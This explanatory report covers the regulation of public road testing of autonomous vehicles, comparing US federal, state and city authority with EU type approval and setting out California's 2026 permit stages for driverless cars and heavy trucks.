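# Public road testing of autonomous vehicles: permits, reporting duties and the consent of bystanders

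## Who has authority over driverless cars on public roads

Public road testing of autonomous vehicles (AVs) means running cars and trucks whose software can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, on ordinary streets while their makers are still developing them. It poses some risk to pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part. Google began such tests in the United States in 2009, and AVs now carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. U.S. federal, state and city governments each have some authority over AVs, under a division of powers that dates from long before software could drive.

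### Why developers test among the public

Developers can test in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, uses results from each in the others. Simulation covers thousands of situations that a car would take far longer to meet on the road, including some too dangerous to stage. On the track, engineers test a real car in staged situations, many drawn from road driving and crash databases, and use the results to check parts of the simulator. Road driving supplies new situations, shows whether the simulator is accurate, and reveals risks that nobody had thought of.

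The main argument for road testing is that it can reveal unknown risks. Simulators have improved a great deal, and Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) described one at Waymo that can generate tornadoes and wandering elephants. But Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard.

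Simulators also get familiar things wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between a simulated drive and the same drive in the real world. If the simulated drive is easier than the real one, the software can pass a test it would fail on the street, and faults in the simulator can lead engineers to spend time on errors that don't occur on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how well the simulated sensors matched real ones and how the car behaved, and even those do not establish which mismatches change the result of a test.

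The same review also describes the limits of road testing. A company would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that its system kills no more often than human drivers do, and a change to the software can require new evidence. No single testing method is enough, and road testing is the only one that exposes other road users to the failures that testers hope to find.

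Waymo (2025) described following the same routine in every new city. It compares the software's driving there with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where needed. The company reported finding fewer peculiarities with each city. If that is right, each new city should need less testing than the last, though the claim comes from a company that wants to expand.

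### Levels of automation

Most regulators and companies use the terms in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society first issued in 2014. It sorts driving features into six levels by how the system and the person share the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
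| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and remains the driver | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks | A feature that drives in slow freeway traffic |
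| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and stops the car safely by itself if it cannot go on | Rides as a passenger | A local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a skilled human could | Rides as a passenger | None in service |

Legal difficulties begin between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. At Level 2, a human is still driving, with driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the car is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a person watching the road. Waymo's taxis use an ADS called Waymo Driver.

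Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which their makers designed them. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that takes parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on one prescribed route and only in daylight. A feature's level is hard to interpret without knowing its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while driving a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder problem.

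Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they intend the finished product to do, and no set of tests can verify them. A Level 4 system therefore stays at Level 4 during testing, even with a safety driver (a trained person whose job is to take over when the software fails) behind the wheel. SAE International says it is incorrect to reclassify such a car as Level 2, which matters if a company tries to avoid testing rules by putting an employee in the seat. But the taxonomy imposes no requirements and has legal force only where lawmakers adopt it. Some state laws use the word "autonomous" for roughly Level 3 and above, although SAE International discourages the term, partly because the software follows its users' commands.

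### Approval beforehand and correction afterwards

Unlike new medicines, new car models do not need federal approval before they are sold in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. Regulators step in mainly when a defect appears.

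The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes how NHTSA handles vehicle safety problems. The agency learns of them from manufacturers, dealers, owners or the police and decides which to pursue. It may ask the company for information and then open an investigation, which generally lasts 4 to 18 months. If it finds a defect, a breach of a standard or an unreasonable safety risk, it can require a recall, in which the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy. Companies also recall vehicles voluntarily. With automated vehicles, the remedy may be an over-the-air software update, which requires no visit to a garage. In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over a software error.

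No federal standard measures how well software drives. A company can fit an automated driving system (ADS) to an ordinary car without federal approval if it keeps the steering wheel and pedals, and most Level 4 vehicles so far have been built this way. It needs an advance exemption from NHTSA to leave those controls out, because the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 of a company's vehicles a year. By March 2026 it had granted one such exemption, to the delivery company Nuro, and was considering another for the robotaxi company Zoox.

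Requiring approval for the software as well would be difficult because there is no agreement on what to measure. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review for the transport department of Washington, D.C., reports that NHTSA acknowledged in December 2024 that the data, methods and metrics needed for comprehensive standards for automated driving systems did not yet exist. The agency instead proposed a voluntary evaluation programme, which has not advanced since the federal administration changed.

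Correcting faults after they appear avoids the problem of measurement, but somebody usually has to encounter the fault on the road first, and a year-long investigation may outlast several versions of the software. NHTSA's leadership seems uneasy with this approach. In a report to Congress, NHTSA described its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as wanting the agency to lead on new technology and not wait for problems to occur.

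### Federal, state and city powers

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle, the states regulate the driver, and cities manage the street. Buckley and colleagues list safety standards, product liability and interstate commerce as federal responsibilities, driver licences, registration, insurance, inspections and traffic law as state responsibilities, and the kerb, infrastructure and some operating permits as city responsibilities.

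In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. Under this arrangement, a manufacturer could certify a new car itself and sell it without prior government approval, while a new driver had to pass a state test. An automated driving system (ADS) fits neither process because it is vehicle equipment that does the work of a licensed driver. Federal regulators do not examine drivers, and state road tests were written for humans.

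When a driverless car runs a red light, the event is a traffic violation under state law, a possible defect under federal law and a safety problem for the city that owns the junction. There may be nobody in the car to ticket. The same fault may also exist in every other car in the fleet, and the company can correct them all with one update. When a person runs a red light, a police officer writes a ticket, the state may eventually suspend the driver's licence, and the manufacturer does not hear about it.

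Governments have responded by regulating matters that usually fall to one another. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, from July 2026, described a New Jersey bill that would create a state equipment rule requiring AVs to carry cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only taxis. NHTSA, which regulates equipment, was meanwhile trying to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of first responders, a matter of street conduct. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were drafting ordinances for robotaxis already testing there. Some states, however, have barred their cities from regulating AVs at all.

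According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, the association of state highway officials holds that the design, construction and performance of vehicles should remain a federal obligation, while states and localities keep primary authority over the rules of the road. This division works well for headlamps and parking, but it does not settle who judges whether a driverless car's software yields properly at a crosswalk, because yielding is then both a rule of the road and part of the vehicle's performance.

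Congress has passed no law settling who has authority over driverless cars on public roads, and states have made their own rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles by February 2026. Their laws differ on permits, the kinds of operation allowed and whether a backup driver must be present. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, wants a national pilot programme that could override state laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

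### Countries that approve vehicles before sale

Many other countries use type approval, in which a public authority examines a model before sale and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to the approved design. The European Union does this under a 2018 regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules extended the method to automated driving, in what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for such systems. Manufacturers must submit to audits of how they manage safety, show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, and keep monitoring it after sale. The forum also took up a parallel text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which calls for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough)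 and results from virtual, track and real-world tests. Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU support the new rules. Because manufacturers must include real-world trials in their evidence, countries that use type approval still have to decide who may run a vehicle on the road before it is approved.

### From the first testing laws to paid service

Google had been testing autonomous vehicles (AVs) for more than two years before Nevada passed the first state law on them in 2011. Nevada gave Google a testing licence the following year. California passed a statute in 2012 and issued testing rules in 2014, which later expanded into a series of separate permits for testing and deployment (offering the vehicle or its service to the public). Buckley and colleagues note that the early state laws were mostly about testing, with small numbers of vehicles.

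The federal government mainly offered advice. NHTSA issued four guidance documents between 2016 and 2020. During that period, in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NHTSA first imposed a standing requirement to report crashes in 2021.

Driverless cars had begun to move from testing to commercial service by 2020. Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads by that year, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), and in October it opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public around Phoenix. By early 2026 driverless taxis were also operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Las Vegas. Waymo counted more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and was planning services in London and Munich. In Washington, D.C., several companies were still only testing because the law did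 not yet allow commercial service.

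## What counts as a test

In early 2026, the same robotaxi with the same software could count as a test vehicle in Washington, D.C., and a commercial taxi in Phoenix. Regulators use the terms "testing" and "deployment" to decide which permit a company needs, whether it may charge a fare and what it must prove beforehand. A company whose activity fits neither term may not have to meet any of these requirements.

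### Three ways to define a test

In ordinary speech, testing a car means driving it to find out how well it works. A law could follow that usage and define a test as driving done to gather data. It could instead go by who is aboard, and count a drive with employees as a test and a drive with members of the public as a service. Or it could define a test as whatever the company does under a testing permit.

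California has moved towards defining a test by its permit. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025), a draft from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, strikes out the old definition of deployment. Under that definition, a company deployed an AV when people other than its own staff and contractors operated it, or when the company sold it, leased it, charged for transport or otherwise offered it commercially outside a testing programme. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now defines deployment as any operation of an AV on public roads outside a testing programme that the department has authorised.

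California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* forbids anyone to run a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the state's rules permit. Under the new wording, a company without a testing permit can no longer argue that its driving is neither a test nor a deployment, because anything outside an authorised test is a deployment and needs its own permit. But the definition is circular, so it gives no guidance on which activities the department should authorise as tests.

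Who is aboard still matters, mainly because passengers might pay. Members of the public may ride in a California test vehicle as long as they pay nothing and the company receives nothing for the ride. A fare would turn the same trip into a service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an earlier set of rules, also barred companies from charging for rides during testing.

The label changes what the company must show. California has one permit for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver and one for deployment. All three require a safety case, but a company testing with a driver can leave out the operational design domain and its arrangements for remote staff. Robotaxi companies must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the 2026 rules did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

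Whether a car is labelled a test sometimes depends more on the law than on how developed the car is. Sweden allows driverless cars only as tests, a restriction the free-market think tank Timbro complains about in *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* ("Who is actually driving?", 2026). A company with years of commercial service elsewhere would still be testing there. The label is also a poor guide to a car's hazards. When California restricted Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026, the restriction covered both its testing and its deployment permits.

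The definitions come apart in four cases.

| Case | Judged by purpose | Judged by who is aboard | Judged by permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in San Francisco, 2016 | Test | Both: Uber staff at the wheel, customers in the back | Neither, since Uber held no permit |
| Tesla's "beta" software in customers' cars | Test | Not a test | Neither, if the software is Level 2 |
| New software sent overnight to a working robotaxi fleet | Partly a test | Service | Deployment |
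| A city that a company has mapped but not opened | Test | Test, until the public rides | Depends on the state |

### Uber's refusal to seek a permit

On December 14, 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in Volvo cars fitted with its own driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car. Uber had no testing permit, and the DMV told it the same day to stop until it had one.

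Uber refused, and Anthony Levandowski, who ran its AV programme, cited the state's 2012 law, which covered technology able to drive a car without a person controlling or monitoring it. Uber's cars still needed a person watching at all times, so in Levandowski's view they were no more autonomous than a Tesla with its driver assistance switched on, and Tesla's customers needed no permit.

Uber's argument failed as a reading of the whole scheme, though it was not an absurd reading of one sentence, because California's testing rules already assumed a person at the wheel. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that the rules requiring a driver took effect in September 2014, and that the state allowed no other kind of testing until April 2018. If a watching employee exempted a car from the law, the 2014 rules would have applied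 to nobody, including the companies that had already obtained permits under them. Uber's argument also confused what its software could do that week with what Uber was building, which is what SAE International's levels depend on.

On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. It obtained a California testing permit the following March.

Under the California DMV's 2026 rules, a car can count as a test vehicle even if a person monitors it and stands ready to take over. The rules also cover any vehicle capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 driving or "designed with the goal" of it. Uber's cars in 2016 would plainly have met that description.

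### Tesla's supervised software

Levandowski's comparison with Tesla is harder to dismiss than the rest of his argument. Tesla has sold driving software to customers for years while continuing to develop it, and classes it as Level 2 driver assistance. Under that classification, the customer is an ordinary driver and California's testing rules do not apply.

Jason Millar and Caitlin Heppner, of the University of Ottawa, disagree. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (2023), they point out that the Tesla owner's manual described many of the car's automated features as "beta" versions. In the software industry, a beta version is nearly ready for release but still needs to be tried by many users in real conditions, and everyone involved expects it to have faults. Since these features had been in beta from the start, Millar and Heppner conclude that Tesla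 was by definition testing them on public roads. According to the evidence they cite, the customers supervising the test had received no formal training for it.

Tesla replaced "beta" with "Supervised" in the name of its main driving product in 2024, but customers' role stayed the same, so the word alone cannot settle whether they are testing. A stronger reason to call their driving a test is that Tesla uses data from their cars to improve the software. But most connected products do something similar, and Waymo also learns from its paying rides. If gathering data were enough to make a test, nearly all modern software would always be in testing, and a testing permit would no longer separate risky driving from routine driving.

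Under a narrower definition, driving would count as a test if the person at the wheel is there to make up for software that its maker is still trying to make independent. That describes Uber's employees and Tesla's customers equally well. The two arrangements look alike to a bystander, though Uber's supervisor was a paid employee with an assigned task. In 2021 Planetizen, a city-planning news site, reported on research that found drivers using Tesla's automation had become less attentive on average. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that once a company understands such a pattern, the misuse is foreseeable. Reimer and the philosopher Nicholas Evans called for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees the testing of new medicines in the United States.

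The opposing argument is that a Tesla owner is legally the driver. They hold a licence, can be ticketed and sued, and are using a product on sale to anyone, like adaptive cruise control. Federal crash reporting also covers some Level 2 crashes, so these cars do get some oversight. This argument works well for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, but less well for one that handles junctions and crossings by itself, because a driver with little to do for long periods is poorly placed to catch a sudden error.

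California has not treated customers' use of the software as testing. In correspondence that became public in 2021, Tesla told the DMV that its city-street driving feature was Level 2, and the department did not ask the company to get a permit. In January 2022 the department told state legislators that it was reconsidering. The 2026 definitions give it more discretion. It may consult any relevant information, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other agencies' reports and the news media, when it decides whether a vehicle has Level 3 to 5 features, so it does not have to accept the company's own classification.

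The phrase "designed with the goal" could still be read two ways. Tesla has long said publicly that it wants its cars to drive without supervision. If that ambition counts as the design goal, the software in customers' cars falls under the testing rules. If the goal means the intended use of the version now on sale, the software falls outside them, because Tesla tells customers to keep watching. The second reading fits SAE International's method better, but it lets a company avoid the rules as long as it keeps a customer in the driver's seat.

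### Overnight updates and unopened cities

A robotaxi company can replace its fleet's driving software overnight and carry the same passengers the next morning under the same permit. Yet the company knows less about the new version than about the old one, which may have driven millions of miles on public roads. For the first few days, the company is partly using the drives to find out whether the new version behaves as it did in simulation and on the track.

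A rule could treat every update as a new test, with employees riding along until the version was shown to be safe. But companies also use updates to correct dangerous faults, and a delay would leave the faulty version on the road or the fleet idle. A sensible rule would have to distinguish a small repair from a rewrite of how the car predicts pedestrians' movements, which an outsider cannot easily do.

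The European Union treats updates as changes to an approved product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that their update procedures work. Software relevant to the approval must carry an identification number, and the car must log which version was running at each recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can then trace a fault to a version, but they cannot use these records to establish beforehand whether a version is safe.

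A new city presents the reverse problem, since the software may have a long record while the streets are unfamiliar. Companies generally begin by mapping the streets with a person driving. California does not count this as testing, because its permit rules apply only when the automated system is driving. Once the system takes over with an employee at the wheel, the company is testing, even if the same version is carrying paying customers in another city.

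A company that takes its software to a new city is mostly testing how well the two fit, and how much it can learn depends on how different the new city is. The EU's definition of an operational design domain expressly includes geographical limits, so a new city can be a new domain. California's 2026 definition mentions environment, time of day, and features of traffic and roads but not geography, although the list is open-ended. The state instead keeps control through the permit, by requiring a company testing without a driver to apply before it makes certain changes to its approved operations.

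### Eriksson's argument that the line has dissolved

A company seems never to quite finish testing, because it keeps releasing updates and entering new cities. Magnus Eriksson of Lund University in Sweden argues that European law now builds in this continued testing. His paper *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) examines Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for approving automated driving systems before sale. The regulation must account for systems whose behaviour in traffic nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory.

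Eriksson starts from Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical skill, or machine learning at scale is too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, that some behaviour appears only when the system interacts with other people in an open environment, so reading the source code would not reveal it.

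According to Eriksson, regulators responded with three changes to how they approve vehicles. They tied approval to an operational design domain, which limits where and when the system may drive. They began to judge how the whole system behaves in traffic scenarios, whereas under older rules they examined the mechanisms of particular components. And they moved towards testing on the road and surveillance after sale, which in Eriksson's view dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment.

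The text of the regulation supports much of this description. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain, and the car must stop itself safely when it reaches them. The approval authority then carries out or witnesses a minimum set of test scenarios from that domain. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h; in another, a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h. The car must keep its lane for at least five minutes, and it must not brake hard for a manhole lid. Some of the trials, such as those at roundabouts and junctions, take place on real roads. Simulation alone is never enough for approval. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority with other evidence that the car would cope.

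Approval begins a long period of reporting. A manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay if its system is driving during a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. It has a month to report certain other events, including driving outside the approved domain, failing to reach a safe stop when one was needed, and new kinds of dangerous situation that forced it to modify the system. Every year it must also show that the car's record on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before sale. This annual duty is the best support for Eriksson's reading, because the evidence on whether the original approval was right comes from public roads.

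Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators put the vehicle on the market and keep adjusting both the rules and the technology afterwards, making the public subjects in a growing laboratory. That conclusion leaves open whether bystanders would be entitled to be asked for their consent.

The legal line remains, however. A manufacturer still needs an approval certificate, and the standard of risk changes once it has one. Before approval, trials on the road may go ahead only "without any risk to other road users", a condition that no drive in traffic could meet if it were taken literally. After approval, the car must avoid "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. Eriksson shows that the certificate can no longer be taken to mark the point at which regulators know the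 car is safe.

### Monitoring after sale

One objection to treating monitored use as a test is that every complex product is monitored after it goes on sale. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare ones. Aviation authorities order repairs to aircraft that have flown for decades, and carmakers recall ordinary cars. If monitoring turned users into experimental subjects, everyone who takes an aspirin or boards a plane would be one, and the word "experiment" would be too broad to be useful. Manufacturers would also be more dangerous if they stopped looking for faults after the sale.

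This reply defeats any argument that rests on monitoring alone, but it does not fully answer Eriksson, because makers establish more about some products than others before selling them. Millar and Heppner observe that even at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to run safety tests on candidate vaccines during or after their release. Vaccine monitoring looks for rare harms after a vaccine has passed trials. When an AV is approved, the central question of whether it is at least as safe as a human driver can still be open, because settling it statistically requires so much driving. Track scenarios can show that a car stops for a pedestrian dummy, but not that it meets the regulation's own definition of reasonable risk.

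A driving system also changes after approval, unlike a vaccine. It may go through several versions in a year, each partly a response to situations the previous version encountered on the road.

The strength of this argument depends on the company. An operator with a long driverless record in similar cities has strong evidence for its application, and monitoring it is like monitoring any other product. A newcomer with a small fleet and a set of passed scenarios is much closer to running an experiment, though the same certificate covers both.

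European law makes some allowance for this by limiting the number of vehicles. Since 2022, manufacturers have sold driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme, capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift the cap for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. The Commission first added technical requirements and test scenarios specific to parking. A defender of the system would call this ordinary caution, in which exposure grows with the evidence. It also resembles what Eriksson means by continuous adjustment, and the way a clinical trial moves from a few participants to many.

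The reply also assumes that the monitoring exists. Antonio Avenoso, who heads the European Transport Safety Council, doubts that it does for the supervised systems now arriving in Europe. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026), he writes that cars able to overtake without direct input from the driver are reaching public roads with no matching change in how Europe monitors safety. The reporting duties in Regulation 2022/1426 do not cover these cars, because the regulation applies only to fully automated vehicles. In Europe as in California, a system with a person in the driver's seat falls outside the stricter rules, whether or not its maker is still learning from every trip.

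## What California requires before a test

Once a car counts as an AV in California, its maker needs a state permit before the software may drive on a public road. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and then apply for deployment. The state approved the current rules on April 28, 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some parts applied at once, while others, such as the duty to staff an emergency telephone line for police and fire crews, applied from July 1. Monthly data reports on test vehicles became due 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August if the count starts on April 28.

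Suppose a company has ten electric cars and wants to run a driverless taxi service in Sacramento.

### Testing with a safety driver

The first application costs $3,600 and covers up to ten cars and twenty safety drivers. Under the California DMV's testing rules, the company must list each car's identification number, licence plate and driving software version, and sign the list under penalty of perjury. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damaged property, through an insurance policy, a surety bond (a third party's guarantee) or a certificate of self-insurance.

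Before a car goes on public roads, the company must test it under controlled conditions that resemble the planned operational design domain as closely as practicable. For a Sacramento taxi, that could mean a closed track with signals, parked cars and dummy cyclists. The company then decides for itself whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the rule requires only that its decision be reasonable.

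A safety driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one penalty point and no at-fault injury crash. A conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years disqualifies them. The company writes and runs its own training course, which must include lessons at the wheel from someone who knows the system, practice in recovering from dangerous situations, and instruction that matches the driver's experience to the maturity of the software. The company sends the DMV an outline of the course and certifies that each driver has completed it.

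The largest part of the application is a description of the safety case. The company has to summarise its evidence on five subjects:

- functional safety, meaning that the car stays safe when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, meaning that the car stays safe when every part works but the design cannot cope with the situation
- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning
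- cybersecurity
- operational safety, meaning the way the company runs and maintains its fleet

The description must also cover 14 topics, from the system's design to the company's response after a crash. The company can postpone four of them until it removes the safety driver from the car: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers.

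The DMV has ten business days to say whether the documents are complete. It then reviews their substance. The regulation sets no deadline for this review, but the DMV must issue the permit if the application is "sufficient" and meets all the requirements. The permit lasts two years.

The rules do not require the company to notify Sacramento or its residents at this stage, so a pedestrian could cross in front of one of the ten cars every morning without the city having been told about the test.

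### Testing without a driver

To apply for a driverless testing permit, the company needs 50,000 miles of autonomous driving on public roads with a safety driver. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 50 days. The miles must come from throughout the operational design domain, so the company could not drive them all on an empty freeway and then open a service downtown. Low-speed vehicles, which cannot exceed 25 miles per hour, need only 10,000 miles.

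The company reports its mileage together with the previous year's crashes, sudden braking and system failures. The regulation sets no maximum for these incidents, so a company with many failures in its 50,000 miles still meets the mileage requirement, and the DMV has to judge what the failures mean.

The company must now notify the local authorities in writing and send a copy of the notice to the DMV. The notice lists the roads the company will use, the start date, the days and hours of testing, the number and type of vehicles, and a person to contact. The regulation gives the local authorities no power to refuse the testing.

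The company also has to publish a plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, who might find the car stopped across a junction or on fire with nobody aboard who knows how it works. The plan must explain how to approach the car, tell whether the software is driving, disconnect the electrical power, check for passengers, cut the bodywork safely and move or tow the car. The company has to offer training to local crews and review the plan at least once a year. It must give the crews the plan's web address at least ten business days before testing begins.

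The company must certify, among other things, that the system is Level 4 or 5, that it is designed to obey traffic law, and that the cars meet federal safety standards or have an exemption. It must also keep a communication link to each car and have remote staff who meet the state's standards. Members of the public may now ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, but the company still cannot charge them.

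The company must apply again, with an updated safety case and 25,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, if it makes any of seven kinds of change. These changes include entering a new area, using a new type of road, raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and changing the days or hours of operation. The Sacramento company would need new approval to extend its daytime tests into the evening, but not to update its driving software.

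### Deployment and paid rides

To get a deployment permit, a company must test its cars for another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver. The deployment rules that the California DMV adopted also require the complete safety case, another notice to local authorities and a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a crash. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain. The DMV cannot approve an application for driverless cars until 30 days after it gives public notice. A deployment permit has no expiry date.

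| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles needed first, cars | None | 50,000 with a safety driver | 50,000 more without one |
| Miles needed first, heavy trucks | None | 500,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 more without one |
| Safety case topics | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Written notice to local authorities | Not required | Required | Required |
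| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No expiry |

With this permit, the Sacramento company may operate its cars as a service, but it still needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The commission licenses limousine firms and regulates Uber and Lyft. In decisions of 2018 and 2020 it created four AV programmes, with a pilot and a deployment programme each for cars with a driver and cars without one. Companies may carry the public in the pilot programmes but may charge fares only in the deployment programmes.

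The company must already hold the matching DMV permit. The commission leaves most questions about driving to the DMV and focuses on passengers. An applicant for driverless service must submit a passenger safety plan that covers situations a taxi driver would normally handle, such as a frightened rider or a passenger with a disability who needs help finding the car.

Cities can also raise objections with the commission, but it can overrule them. In August 2023 it allowed Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had opposed this because stopped robotaxis were getting in the way of fire crews.

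A company can avoid the AV programmes if the law treats a person as the driver. In 2025 Tesla obtained the commission's ordinary charter permit and began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee at the wheel of each car. The cars used Level 2 driver assistance, so the service did not need the commission's AV permits.

### What the DMV verifies

The regulations do not require a road test of the software like the one a new driver takes, and the DMV relies mostly on documents the company has written.

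The California DMV can check some of a company's statements against other records. It uses safety drivers' names and licence numbers to issue their permits, and companies must enrol these drivers in a programme that alerts employers when a driver's record changes. It can also compare crash reports with those the company sent to NHTSA. The department reviews the safety case and may bring in outside experts, but its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the adopted rules, states that the company need only describe its evidence. The department thought the full evidence could be too technical and lengthy to require with every application.

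The company itself certifies many of the other requirements, including the training of its safety drivers, the software's compliance with traffic law and its defences against hacking. The application for deployment includes a certificate that the company is satisfied, from its own tests, that the cars are safe for public roads.

The DMV must then also be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of a crash, death or injury. This requirement is in the section of the regulation on how the DMV reviews applications, so the company's certificate alone is not enough. Covington's summary of the rules instead cites the section on the certificate. But the DMV bases its decision on the information and certificates that the company has submitted, and as Covington points out, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

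This arrangement resembles the federal one, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles, except that California officials read the file before the car goes into service and can refuse the permit. Companies submit their deployment documents under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can immediately suspend a deployment permit if a company has misrepresented the safety of its system. These penalties deter lying better than they deter overconfidence, which is probably the more common problem with a new technology.

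### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

Until 2026 California barred AVs with a maximum loaded weight of 10,001 pounds or more. Reuters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads, and that the DMV had since been working on rules to admit them (Mishra, 2026). The bill, which the Teamsters union supported, would have required a trained person in the cab. Newsom said he vetoed it because the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

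Trucks go through the same stages as cars but must log ten times the mileage, which is 500,000 miles at each stage and a million before driverless deployment. A company may drive up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage in other states if it files the same reports that California would require. The roads must be the same as those it plans to use in California, or comparable to them. According to the California DMV, comparable roads share features such as road type, speeds, climate and signs, and the department decides whether the evidence is good enough. This allowance favours companies with a record elsewhere. Aurora, for example, had been testing in Texas since 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

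Autonomous trucks still may not carry some loads, including hazardous materials that require a warning placard, bulk liquids in tankers, oversize loads and household goods being moved. Driverless trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. Safety drivers in trucks must follow the legal limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. Vehicles of this weight may not carry passengers as a service, except buses under 14,001 pounds that a public body or university runs, alone or with a partner.

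The DMV issued the first permits in August 2026. Guthrie (2026), in *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*, reported on August 14 that Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, had received one. Four days later Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, named Aurora as another early recipient. Don Burnette, Kodiak's chief executive, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation". These first trucks still have a person in the cab because every company starts with a safety driver.

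Lockridge also reported that the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, were suing the DMV over the rules, as the union had promised to do when the state adopted them in April. Industry representatives told ABC7 News that driverless trucks, which need no rest breaks, could run for nearly 24 hours a day. That appeals to freight companies but threatens drivers. The DMV had issued permits by mid-August despite the suit.

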